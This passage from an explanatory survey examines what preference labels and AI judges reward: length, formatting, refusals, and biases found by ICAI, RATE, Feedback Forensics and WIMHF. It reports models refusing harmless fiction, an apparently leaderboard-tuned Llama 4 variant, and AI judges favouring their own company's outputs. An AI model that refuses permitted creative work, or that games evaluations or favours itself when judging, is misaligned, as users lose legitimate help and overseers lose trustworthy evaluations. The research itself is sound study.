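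When a separate group of 50 people rated principles one at a time, GCAI's advantage disappeared. ICAI's principles averaged slightly higher on all nine questions, but only the fairness difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that a constitution's quality depends on more than the quality of its individual principles. The two lists support this. Most of ICAI's principles are reasonable but express nearly the same preference for clear, detailed or well-structured answers, and the list leaves out harm and bias.

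The survey can't show that the written reasons made the difference, because GCAI also had the PRISM statements. Those statements mention safety and fairness far more often, and all 70 comments that cited safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI's constitution. A fairer test would add the same PRISM principles to ICAI's list. The participants also weren't the people who had labelled the pairs, so the survey measures whether the public approves of a constitution, not whether it describes the annotators. The researchers regard it as an inherent limitation that several constitutions may explain the same annotations equally well.

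They then trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, one on each constitution. Following Constitutional AI, each copy learned from revised answers to 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses, and then from AI preferences on about 4,000 more. The two models performed almost identically on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 further unsafe prompts, the researchers read and categorised the answers themselves:

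| Theme found in the answers | GCAI model | ICAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |
| Harm reduction or redirection | 75% | 37% |
| Harmless resources and advice | 66% | 39% |

The principles clearly affected the models' behaviour, but this comparison has the same weakness as the survey. A list that includes "avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" should produce a safer model than one about clarity and detail, whether or not any annotator was considering harm when they chose.

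### Changing one feature at a time

The other remedy is to change one feature of a response and collect a new label, but it is hard to change one feature without changing others.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a partial solution for studying reward models. Their method has a language model rewrite a response to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. It compares the rewards for the two rewrites and ignores the original. For example, if the language model fixes spelling mistakes whenever it rewrites a text, both rewrites have correct spelling, so this side effect cancels out.

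The researchers tested this on film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then measured whether starting with a vowel affected the reward, which it shouldn't. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect.

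For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of responses with and without each attribute. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was designed to correct this bias in another, and its improvement over that model looked smaller under RATE than under the simple comparison.

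The method depends on the side effects being the same in both directions and on the reward model scoring them separately from the attribute under study. Length may break the first condition, because a model can lengthen an answer by adding filler but shorten it by removing useful detail. The instructions also help define the attribute, since "make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" lead to different rewrites.

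RATE measures what reward models respond to, and a reward model may not respond to the same things as the people whose labels trained it. To study annotators, researchers would have to ask people to choose between the two rewrites. They could then count the choices, without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model fits pairs made by editing.

Social scientists use a related design called a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options whose features the researcher randomizes. Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto set out the statistical theory in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). For chatbot responses, a researcher could write four versions of each answer, one for each combination of length (short or long) and number of examples (few or many), and show each annotator two of them chosen at random. Length and number of examples would then vary independently,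 so the researcher could estimate the average effect of each on the choice.

That average would depend on which versions the experiment included, and opposite effects on different people could cancel out. It also wouldn't show how the feature affected choices. Annotators might choose a longer answer because they like length, or because they take length as a sign of effort. An annotator might also deny that even a well-established cause affected their choice, as the shoppers did with the position of the stockings.

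### When nobody intended the principle

Findeis and colleagues warn against reading constitutions as annotators' reasoning. This warning applies especially to demographic groups, because someone with an agenda could pick whichever explanation supports a stereotype.

An ICAI study of PRISM shows how a principle could predict annotators' choices without explaining them. Annotators born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, so the researchers ran ICAI on 30 pairs in which these annotators had preferred its response to another model's. The resulting constitutions favoured concise answers, but this doesn't show that people from the region value brevity, because Mistral-7B wrote the winning response in every pair. Any trait that set its responses apart would have predicted the labels, whether the annotators liked that trait, disliked it or never noticed it.

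Findeis and colleagues add that an undesirable principle is still a concern if it fits the labels, even if nobody followed it on purpose.

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. "Select the response that doesn't emphasise sustainability" therefore predicts choices well, but most of the annotators probably wouldn't endorse it as a rule, since 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. They more likely rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, but a reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers to users who ask about it. A developer can guard against this by adding pairs in which the user asks about sustainability. The new labels would also show whether the annotators' apparent dislike of the topic persists when it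 is relevant.

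## What biases have extracted principles revealed in human feedback?

Audits of human feedback have repeatedly found that people tend to choose responses that are longer, better formatted and more direct. Other preferences, including those about refusing harmful requests, reverse between datasets. Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on what the developer wanted from the feedback. A preference for long answers is a problem if annotators were supposed to judge accuracy, but not if the product's users also want detail.

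### Length, lists and vagueness

To look for biases with ICAI, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, and tested them on those pairs. They then hand-picked the principles that looked problematic and tested these on 13,253 pairs from three datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Because they selected for problems, their list isn't a balanced picture of what annotators like. The second test was large enough that most of its figures are unlikely to be due to chance.

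The table gives each principle's accuracy, with its coverage in brackets. An accuracy below 50% means annotators more often chose the response that went against the principle.

| Select the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| contains redundant information | 45% (7%) | 40% (13%) | 35% (3%) |
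| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

Annotators seem to like length but not repetition. The judge found one response "overly lengthy" in 97% of Arena and PRISM pairs, so it was probably voting for the longer one, and the first row probably reflects a preference for length rather than padding. In the second row, when the judge found redundant information in one response, annotators usually chose the other. The preference for length appeared in PRISM even though its creators had instructed the models to keep their responses short.

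Annotators in all three datasets rejected the vaguer response at least 70% of the time. PRISM's annotators, who were discussing controversial topics, tended to choose the more neutral response, while Arena's voters tended to reject it. The AlpacaEval figure for neutrality comes from only about 14 pairs, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

AlpacaEval and Arena annotators also slightly favoured responses that took a definitive stance without nuance. This could be a bias towards assertiveness, but Findeis and colleagues suggest annotators may have been reacting against models that hedge too much.

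### How much of the dataset a bias affects

The numbered-list principle has the highest accuracy in the table, 73% on AlpacaEval, but it applies to only 12 of every 100 pairs. It is right on about nine of those and wrong on three, a surplus of six. The length principle is right only 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena, but it applies to almost every pair. In every 100 pairs, it is right on about 55 and wrong on 42, a surplus of nearly 14. A reward model trained on all the labels would therefore get more than twice as much net evidence for length on Arena as for lists on AlpacaEval.

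Accuracy is also less reliable when coverage is low. The list figure for AlpacaEval comes from about 79 pairs, so its margin of error is around ten percentage points. In the full results, "assigns sole blame without context" has an accuracy of 80% on AlpacaEval, but this is based on only five pairs.

In *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring the traits that feedback encourages and models show, Findeis and colleagues combine accuracy and coverage into one number called strength:

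strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is another name for coverage. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far two sets of choices agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of relevant pairs on which the trait's vote matches the label, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The toolkit sets p_e to 0.5 because the order of the two responses is random.

Suppose an AI judge finds one response friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs, and the annotator chose that response in 42 of the 60. Then p_o is 42/60 = 0.7, κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4, and the strength of friendliness is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Strength equals ICAI's net score (matches minus mismatches) divided by the number of pairs, which here is (42 − 18) / 100. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means annotators tend to reject the response that shows more of the trait.

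### What Arena voters reward

Findeis and colleagues applied the toolkit to 10,000 English conversations collected from Chatbot Arena in the summer of 2024. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, voted on 40 traits they had assembled from earlier work. A fixed list makes datasets easy to compare, and users can run ICAI to add missing traits.

Voters tended to favor structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) most strongly, followed by factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). They tended to reject conciseness (−0.09), an avoidant tone (−0.07), admissions of uncertainty (−0.05) and refusals (−0.05).

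The result for factual correctness is weaker than it looks. Two of the researchers labelled ten traits by hand on 101 pairs to check the AI judge, Gemini. Where they and Gemini both considered a trait relevant, they picked the same response 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. Gemini also tended to rate longer, better formatted and more confident responses as more correct. Such responses may be more correct to some extent, but some of the apparent reward for accuracy may also be a reward for presentation. Users of the toolkit's web app, Feedback Forensics, can click on a value to read the pairs behind it, which is sensible before relying on a result like this.

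The average over all conversations also hides differences between tasks. The first version of the paper, by Findeis and colleagues, compares the strength of several traits on three kinds of writing:

| Trait | Professional emails | CVs and cover letters | Songwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| More concise | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| More formal language | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
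| More structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| More personal pronouns | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Voters preferred concise emails but longer CVs and songs, which seems to reflect sensible judgments about each task more than a general preference for long answers. Applying the same correction for "verbosity bias" to all prompts would therefore get either emails or CVs wrong. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since each task covers only part of the 10,000 conversations and the table shows the five traits that varied most.

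### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The same method can describe a model's traits. The toolkit compares the judge's votes with labels that always pick the target model's response, instead of with human choices. A high strength then means that the model shows the trait more than whatever it is compared with.

Findeis and colleagues used this to compare the experimental Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered on Chatbot Arena with the version it released to the public. They no longer had access to the experimental model, so they used responses that Arena's operators had published and gave the same prompts to the public version. The experimental model was more verbose (0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96), sounded more enthusiastic (0.95) and engaged more with the user (0.95). It was less concise (−0.75) and less formal (−0.37), and followed the requested output format somewhat less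 strictly (−0.14).

A strength of 0.97 is close to the maximum. If the judge found a difference in length in every pair, it picked the Arena version as wordier in 98 or 99 of every 100. Verbosity and heavy formatting are among the traits that Arena voters rewarded most in the 2024 data. This fits the suspicion that Meta tuned this version for the leaderboard, although the comparison can't establish how Meta trained it.

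### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF, their method based on sparse autoencoders, to seven datasets. The table shows some of their findings. Each change in win rate is response A's win rate when A has more of the feature than B, minus its win rate when B has more, with the difference in length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
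|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
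| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 | 11% |

On Arena, if two responses are the same length and only one refuses, the refusal wins about 34% of the time. Except that it controls for length, the change in win rate is on the same scale as κ, so multiplying it by the share of pairs gives an approximate strength of −0.31 × 0.16 = −0.05. This matches the figure for refusals in *Feedback Forensics*, which used some of the same votes but a different method. The strength is small next to the 0.17 for formatting. For a developer concerned about safety, the 31-point change matters more than the strength because it describes how people vote in the cases where a model has to decide whether to refuse.

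In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, the labels tend to favour the response that didn't go along with a harmful request. The same person could easily vote differently in the two settings, so the difference doesn't have to mean that Arena voters have worse morals. An Arena voter has usually just asked for the content and judges whether the model delivered it. In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers deliberately provoked the model and had to pick the more harmful reply, which the dataset records as rejected.

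*Preference learning in shades of gray*, a 2026 audit of hand-picked features, found that annotators rejected toxic responses more often and modestly preferred longer responses, but that refusals hardly distinguished chosen from rejected responses.

Because WIMHF's features differ between datasets, Movva and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini judge the same general features on 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature tested. Reddit users also liked a critical stance that emphasised negative consequences, which Community Alignment's annotators disliked. Part of this difference may arise because the Reddit pairs are comments written by people.

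The result for informality on Arena seems to contradict ICAI's audit, in which voters chose the "more casual and friendly" response only 43% of the time. The two audits used different releases of the data and different judges, and only WIMHF controlled for length. If casual responses tend to be shorter, length may explain some of the losses that ICAI attributes to a casual tone.

Developers often combine several feedback datasets before training. A mixture of Arena and HH-RLHF would reward refusals in some pairs and punish them in others, and a standard reward model cannot distinguish between the settings the pairs came from. Even on its own, HH-RLHF could teach a model never to express uncertainty, which its annotators may have disliked because they wanted a helpful answer. Movva and colleagues note that this would fit earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

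### Mistaking a feature for a value

Emphasising sustainability carries a 34-point penalty in Community Alignment, and the response pairs suggest that this is because the topic was out of place. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. Another wanted to build a website as a beginner, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Even someone who cares a great deal about the climate could find these answers annoying, so the penalty need not reflect indifference to the environment.

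The request for responses with diverse values probably caused this, because the model worked a value into its answer whether or not the question called for one. Responses that didn't emphasise community ties also gained 20 points, those that didn't emphasise technology gained 19, and those that avoided an economic framing gained 14. Responses that offered cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details lost 25 points. It's much more likely that people wanted an answer to their question than that they disliked nature, community, technology, economics and religion, since direct, practical answers had the largest positive effect in the dataset.

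Values may still play some part. The effect of sustainability varied significantly with the annotators' politics and country, although people in different groups may also have asked different questions.

Classifying feedback by value from the start leads to a related problem. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) drew seven categories of human values from journals in philosophy and the social study of technology. Five researchers used these to label 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, with high agreement on a shared sample of 200 (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The team then trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other training datasets. In a check of 500 results, people judged 84% correct.

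In the hand-labelled sample, 37% of the texts fell under "information seeking" and 31% under "wisdom and knowledge", compared with 3% under "justice and human or animal rights". Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour useful information over social and civic values. But each label covers a whole conversation, including the user's question, so the percentages mostly reflect what people asked about. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel, for example, counts as "wisdom and knowledge".

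In the full HH-RLHF dataset, wisdom and knowledge accounts for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights accounts for 1.76% of both. If these figures measured what annotators valued, they would show almost no preference for any category. A simpler explanation for the similarity is that the two texts in a pair share the whole conversation up to the last reply. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, so it may often have missed the part that differed.

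Value Imprint is more useful as a survey of what the data covers. Fewer than 2% of the conversations in the dataset concern justice or rights, so a reward model sees few examples of those subjects. Reading thousands of conversations also revealed specific bad labels. In one conversation, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply offered a suggestion instead of objecting.

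### Changing the labels, and whose values decide

After an audit finds an unwanted preference, a developer can look up the pairs that express it and change them. Movva and colleagues tried this with refusals on Arena. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest. In these pairs, a refusal had typically lost to a response containing unsafe content. They then trained small reward models on the original and altered labels and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

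Trained on the original labels, the reward model answered only 8.9% of the safety questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. It had evidently learned to prefer the unsafe response. Flipping 1,000 labels raised its accuracy to 46.2%, while its scores on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. A fairly small number of labels had therefore caused much of the problem.

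When Movva and colleagues recalculated the models' Elo scores with the same flips, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places on the leaderboard. A 112-point gain would raise a model's expected share of the votes against an evenly matched opponent from 50% to about 66%. Newer models with high scores tended to lose the most, perhaps because they refuse less often.

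The people who cast the flipped votes deliberately chose the model that gave them what they asked for. Movva and colleagues call these votes misaligned, but they are applying their own standard, that a safe refusal should beat an unsafe answer, rather than the voters'. The higher benchmark score doesn't show that the researchers were right, because the benchmark's creators also had to decide which responses counted as safe.

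Many people would accept that standard for a story that sexualises a child, but it is harder to apply to some of the other pairs. In one of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a user asked for a mock interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash, who hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote the black comedy, and the other refused because of the "implied harmful acts". The voter preferred the comedy, and a novelist might well agree. Flipping this label would teach a reward model to favour squeamish refusals of fiction, and good scores on mathematics wouldn't reveal the problem.

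The purpose of the labels also matters. A company that trains a model is responsible for what the model does, so it has good reason to overrule voters who reward dangerous answers. The operators of a leaderboard meant to show what users prefer have less reason to flip votes, because the adjusted ranking no longer measures those preferences. They could publish the adjusted ranking next to the original, along with the written rule for flipping votes, so that readers can decide whether they agree with the rule.

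## Do human annotators and AI judges reward the same things?

People and AI judges mostly reward the same traits, but to different degrees, and they have opposite preferences on a few. A developer who replaces human annotators with an AI judge needs to know whether the judge will repeat people's preference for long, well-formatted answers, exaggerate it or add other preferences. To test this, researchers have people and AI judges label the same pairs of answers, then measure how strongly each group favors each trait.

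### What an agreement rate hides

Suppose people and two AI judges label the same 100 pairs of responses, and each judge agrees with the people on 70 of them. One response is longer in every pair, and one is friendlier in 60 pairs. The last two columns give each trait's strength (matches minus mismatches, divided by all 100 pairs).

| Annotator | Chose the longer response | Chose the friendlier response | Strength of length | Strength of friendliness |
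|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 of 100 | 36 of 60 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Judge X | 75 of 100 | 36 of 60 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Judge Y | 55 of 100 | 15 of 60 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

A model trained on judge X's labels would probably become long-winded and one trained on judge Y's labels would become cold, but the agreement rate doesn't show either problem.

Matching people's average preferences isn't enough either. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models rate pairs of code, and concludes that a model can learn the "shape" of human opinions without learning what drives people's individual decisions. A model with a steady bias in one direction can even match the typical human rating by accident. A good comparison therefore reports both the traits that people and models reward and their agreement on individual pairs.

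Comparing annotators and judges also requires measuring the same traits in every set of labels. Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI separately on expert and non-expert labels for 1,000 MultiPref pairs. ICAI kept three principles for the experts, including "provides more detailed explanations", and five for the non-experts, including "provides a more detailed analysis". These two principles may describe the same preference, but the lists don't show which group holds it more strongly. VibeCheck's two runs had no axis name in common. Findeis and colleagues therefore used their fixed list of 40 traits for their main comparison.

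### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo

MultiPref is well suited to this comparison because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled every pair. Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash's votes on the traits to measure which ones the human annotators and the AI judge reward. The table shows the five traits with the largest differences in strength.

| Trait | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Non-expert 1 | Non-expert 2 | GPT-4 Turbo |
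|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Human annotators and AI judges rewarded and penalised the same traits in all five sets of labels, with modest differences. The first set of experts chose the more verbose response about 66% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it about 70% of the time.

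Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules than people, and non-experts simpler rules than experts. If so, a short list of traits would explain more of the choices made by AI judges and non-experts. *Under the Surface* (2024) offers some support from older models. When two sentences differed sharply in wording, the preferences of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 followed these local cues more closely than people's did.

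But the MultiPref figures have other possible explanations. For four of the five traits, the experts' strengths are 12 to 16% lower than the non-experts'. An annotator with the non-experts' tastes would produce nearly the same pattern by choosing at random on about 15% of pairs, or by deciding those pairs on something the list measures badly, such as accuracy. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the experts were careful or inconsistent.

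GPT-4 Turbo's strengths for verbosity and conciseness are nearly the same as the non-experts', but its strength is about 14% higher for structured formatting, 27% higher for bold and italics, and 36% higher for formal language. Greater consistency alone would raise all the strengths by the same proportion, so GPT-4 Turbo seems to have had an extra preference for formality and formatting.

Each human column also combines labels from many people, whereas GPT-4 Turbo is a single annotator. If some people like bold text and others dislike it, their preferences partly cancel out, so human labels can look less predictable even if each person follows a simple rule.

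### Two comparisons from 2024

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared Chatbot Arena voters with 32 language models on 5,240 pairs of responses. GPT-4 Turbo rated the responses on nearly all of 29 properties, such as friendliness, admitting limits and the number of errors at three levels of severity. The researchers then fitted separate regressions for the voters and each model on different kinds of request.

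When two responses were otherwise equal, people chose the one with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 76% of the time. For moderate errors, the rates were 52% and 58%, and minor errors made almost no difference to either. People disliked responses that admitted limits and preferred those that supported an opinion they had expressed. Li and colleagues also found that models of similar size had similar preferences however they were trained, and that alignment training changed a model's preferences only slightly.

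Penalising errors more than people do doesn't seem to fit with having simpler rules, but GPT-4 Turbo had also labelled the errors. If it wrongly labelled a correct statement as a severe error when rating the responses, it would probably also count that statement against the response when choosing between them, and the regression would treat this as sensitivity to errors. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it reported, but they saw its answers before giving their own.

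*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Kim et al., 2024) compares what models reward as judges with what they produce as writers. It ranks factors such as length, fluency and made-up content by how well each one predicts preferences about summaries, advice and answers based on documents. Among eight models, the highest correlation with the human ranking was 0.822 for judging but only 0.289 for writing.

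To measure what each model prefers when it writes, Oh and colleagues prompted it to write responses that deserved scores from 1 to 5, and treated those written for higher scores as preferred. GPT-4o's score for length in summaries was 0.978 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the summary meant to be better was almost always longer. People cared most about whether a summary kept the intent and formality of the original. They also tended to dislike summaries with many new words, but GPT-4o used more new words in the summaries it meant to be better.

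The writing test may exaggerate the difference. Leaving things out is an easy way to write a deliberately bad summary, so the result may not reflect how the model writes when the goal is a good one. The correlation for judges may understate the difference, because it compares how factors are ranked and ignores how strongly each is rewarded. A judge that rewarded every factor twice as strongly as people do would still get a perfect score.

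### Finding differences that nobody listed

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) adapted WIMHF, which finds features with a sparse autoencoder, to look for differences that no prepared list would contain. The study combined 27,734 response pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then chose a response in each pair.

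WIMHF needs a new autoencoder for every dataset, but here the researchers could use one for all three because the same judges had labelled everything. Eighteen of the autoencoder's 32 features had a description that passed a test like WIMHF's. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much it changed a response's win rate, controlling for the difference in length between the two responses. They did this once with people's labels and once with each judge's.

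| The response… | Difference between people and AI judges |
|---|---|
| focuses on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, not flexibility or uncertainty | Raises the win rate with all three judges and lowers it with people |
| states a personal view without disclaimers about being an AI | Lowers the win rate only with Claude |
| fulfils a harmful or inappropriate request instead of refusing | Effect about 6 points lower with Claude and GPT-5.1 than with people |
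| fulfils a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing | Effect about 4 points lower with Claude than with people |
| stresses personal growth and resilience, not emotions, empathy or spirituality | Lowers the win rate with everyone, but at least 7 points less with people |

The reversals are stronger evidence than the small gaps. Claude chose the second response 61% of the time, although the order was random. This rate would result if Claude ignored the content in about 22% of pairs and chose the second response in all of those. Such a position bias would make all of Claude's other preferences look weaker, so it could produce a gap of a few points, but it couldn't turn a positive effect into a negative one.

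The comparison also treats people as a single annotator, although their preferences about refusals and tone differ between the three datasets. Many of the people were judging answers to their own requests, while the models followed a general judging prompt. Some of the differences between people and models may therefore come from the different tasks they were given.

Each judge agreed with people on 68 to 71% of pairs and with the other judges on about 82%. If the judges' disagreements with people were unrelated, two judges would agree only about 58% of the time. A panel of models from different companies may therefore repeat a shared bias instead of cancelling it out. Some of these shared disagreements could be harmless, though, since judges that are good at predicting the majority's choice will all disagree with the same unusual labels.

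Features can also help explain a known bias. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Some of this apparent favouritism may be a disagreement about refusals. In about a quarter of the pairs where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, the feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active.

Wedgwood and colleagues also applied the method to Reddit questions about law and academic life, with GPT-5.1 as the only AI judge. Reddit users appeared to favour automated replies that pointed to outside resources, short informal answers about academia, and legal advice that encouraged people to act for themselves. GPT-5.1 appeared to favour the opposite.

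These results need checking, because GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs, while random choices would have agreed on 50%. GPT-5.1 may have systematically chosen the less popular answer, but reversed human labels would also turn an agreement rate of 70%, the usual figure in the main dataset, into 30%. A reversal would also explain why Reddit users seemed so fond of automated replies. If the labels are reversed, people and GPT-5.1 agree on many of the points where they seem to differ.

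### Readable features or accurate predictions

Wedgwood and colleagues also compared five methods of finding features, each of which produced 32. They counted how many of each method's features had a description that passed the test, and measured predictive performance by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Features with a valid description | AUC for the three judges |
|---|---|---|
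| Principal component analysis of the differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Neural network trained on the judge's choices, then principal component analysis | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Neural network trained on the judge's choices, then a sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

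The neural networks predicted the judges far better, but people could interpret few of the networks' features. Wedgwood and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges' choices depend on the embeddings in a nonlinear way. The networks also had the advantage of training on the judge's labels and using the prompt.

The 32 readable autoencoder features predicted the AI judges' choices with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.66, lower than expected if the judges followed simple rules. Movva and colleagues' features averaged 0.672 for human labels on a different mix of datasets. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that readable features explain AI judges' choices better than human ones. The networks' high scores suggest that the judges are fairly consistent, but that doesn't mean they follow simple rules.

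### When an AI judge also labels the traits

To compare people with AI judges, researchers usually have another AI model decide which response is friendlier, more formal or more accurate. If that model makes the same mistakes as the AI judges, the comparison will favour the judges.

Suppose a person always chooses the more accurate response, and the model that labels accuracy is right in 64% of pairs. The person's choices will match the model's labels 64% of the time, which gives a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.28. An AI judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the labelling model will get a kappa of 1. It will appear to favor accuracy far more than the person does, although it chooses the less accurate response in 36% of pairs.

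Gemini's 64% agreement with people on factual correctness comes from the 101 Chatbot Arena pairs that two of the researchers behind *Feedback Forensics* labelled by hand, without seeing any model's choices. The table shows how often the two researchers chose the same response, and how often models matched their combined label. When a model voted three times, its choice counted only if all three votes agreed.

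| Trait | The two people with each other | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one vote | Gemini 2.5 Flash, three votes | GPT-5-mini, three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 89% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| More structured formatting | 92% | 89% | 91% | 95% |
| More confident | 67% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| More factually correct | 90% | 64% | 78% | 96% |

The models can score higher than the people because the combined label leaves out pairs on which the two people chose opposite responses. The results are reassuring for verbosity and formatting, which are among the traits that matter most in the MultiPref comparison. The result for factual correctness is less certain. The published agreement figures imply that both people considered it relevant in only about ten pairs, so even GPT-5-mini's 96% is weak evidence.

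People also found it hard to decide whether a trait applied at all. Their average kappa on this question was 0.34, and only 0.09 for politeness, barely better than chance. Strength depends on how often a trait applies, so this uncertainty affects the results even when everyone agrees on which response is more polite.

Changing the labelling model can reverse a result. Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 redo the votes Gemini had cast in a comparison of ten chatbots with GPT-4o. The two models usually ranked the chatbots similarly on a given trait (median correlation 0.83). But Gemini 2.5 Pro came out more polite than GPT-4o under Gemini's votes (strength 0.47) and less polite under Claude's (−0.22). On average, neither model favoured its own family by much.

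If Gemini misread politeness in MultiPref, the error would affect the results for all the annotators, since Gemini's votes on the traits were the same for each. It would distort the comparison between people and GPT-4 Turbo only if GPT-4 Turbo misread politeness in the same way. Gemini comes from a different company, but judges agreed closely in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, which suggests that this is only a partial safeguard. When Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the traits on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, non-experts still rewarded verbosity more than experts did (0.35 versus 0.23).

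Autoencoders avoid part of the problem because no AI judge decides a feature's value. A program can also measure length and formatting without an AI judge, by counting words and bold text.

For traits such as accuracy and politeness, researchers still need people to check the labels. In November 2026, five newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, voted on the same 101 pairs in both orders, so researchers can discard votes that change with the order. A larger set of human trait labels would help more, especially on pairs where people and the AI judge chose different responses, because the models' shared mistakes matter most there.

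## Can readable rules be learned for one person or one group?

Researchers can learn some readable rules, mostly about style and format, from one person's behaviour, but they need better evidence than a handful of choices. The audits of human and AI feedback drew on thousands of labels, whereas a single user may supply ten. Suppose a user has labelled 12 pairs. A principle that predicts no better than a coin flip has about a 2% chance of matching at least 10 of the labels. If a method tries 20 unrelated principles of this kind, at least one will match that many about a third of the time.

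Each choice between two responses answers only one yes-or-no question. An edit gives more information, because we can see which words the user objected to and what they wanted instead, and nobody has to pay them for it. Suppose an assistant drafts "Dear Ms Patel, please find attached the report", and the user changes it to "Hi Anna, here's the report". We still don't know why they changed it. The user may like informal emails in general, or may just know Anna well.

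### Learning from edits

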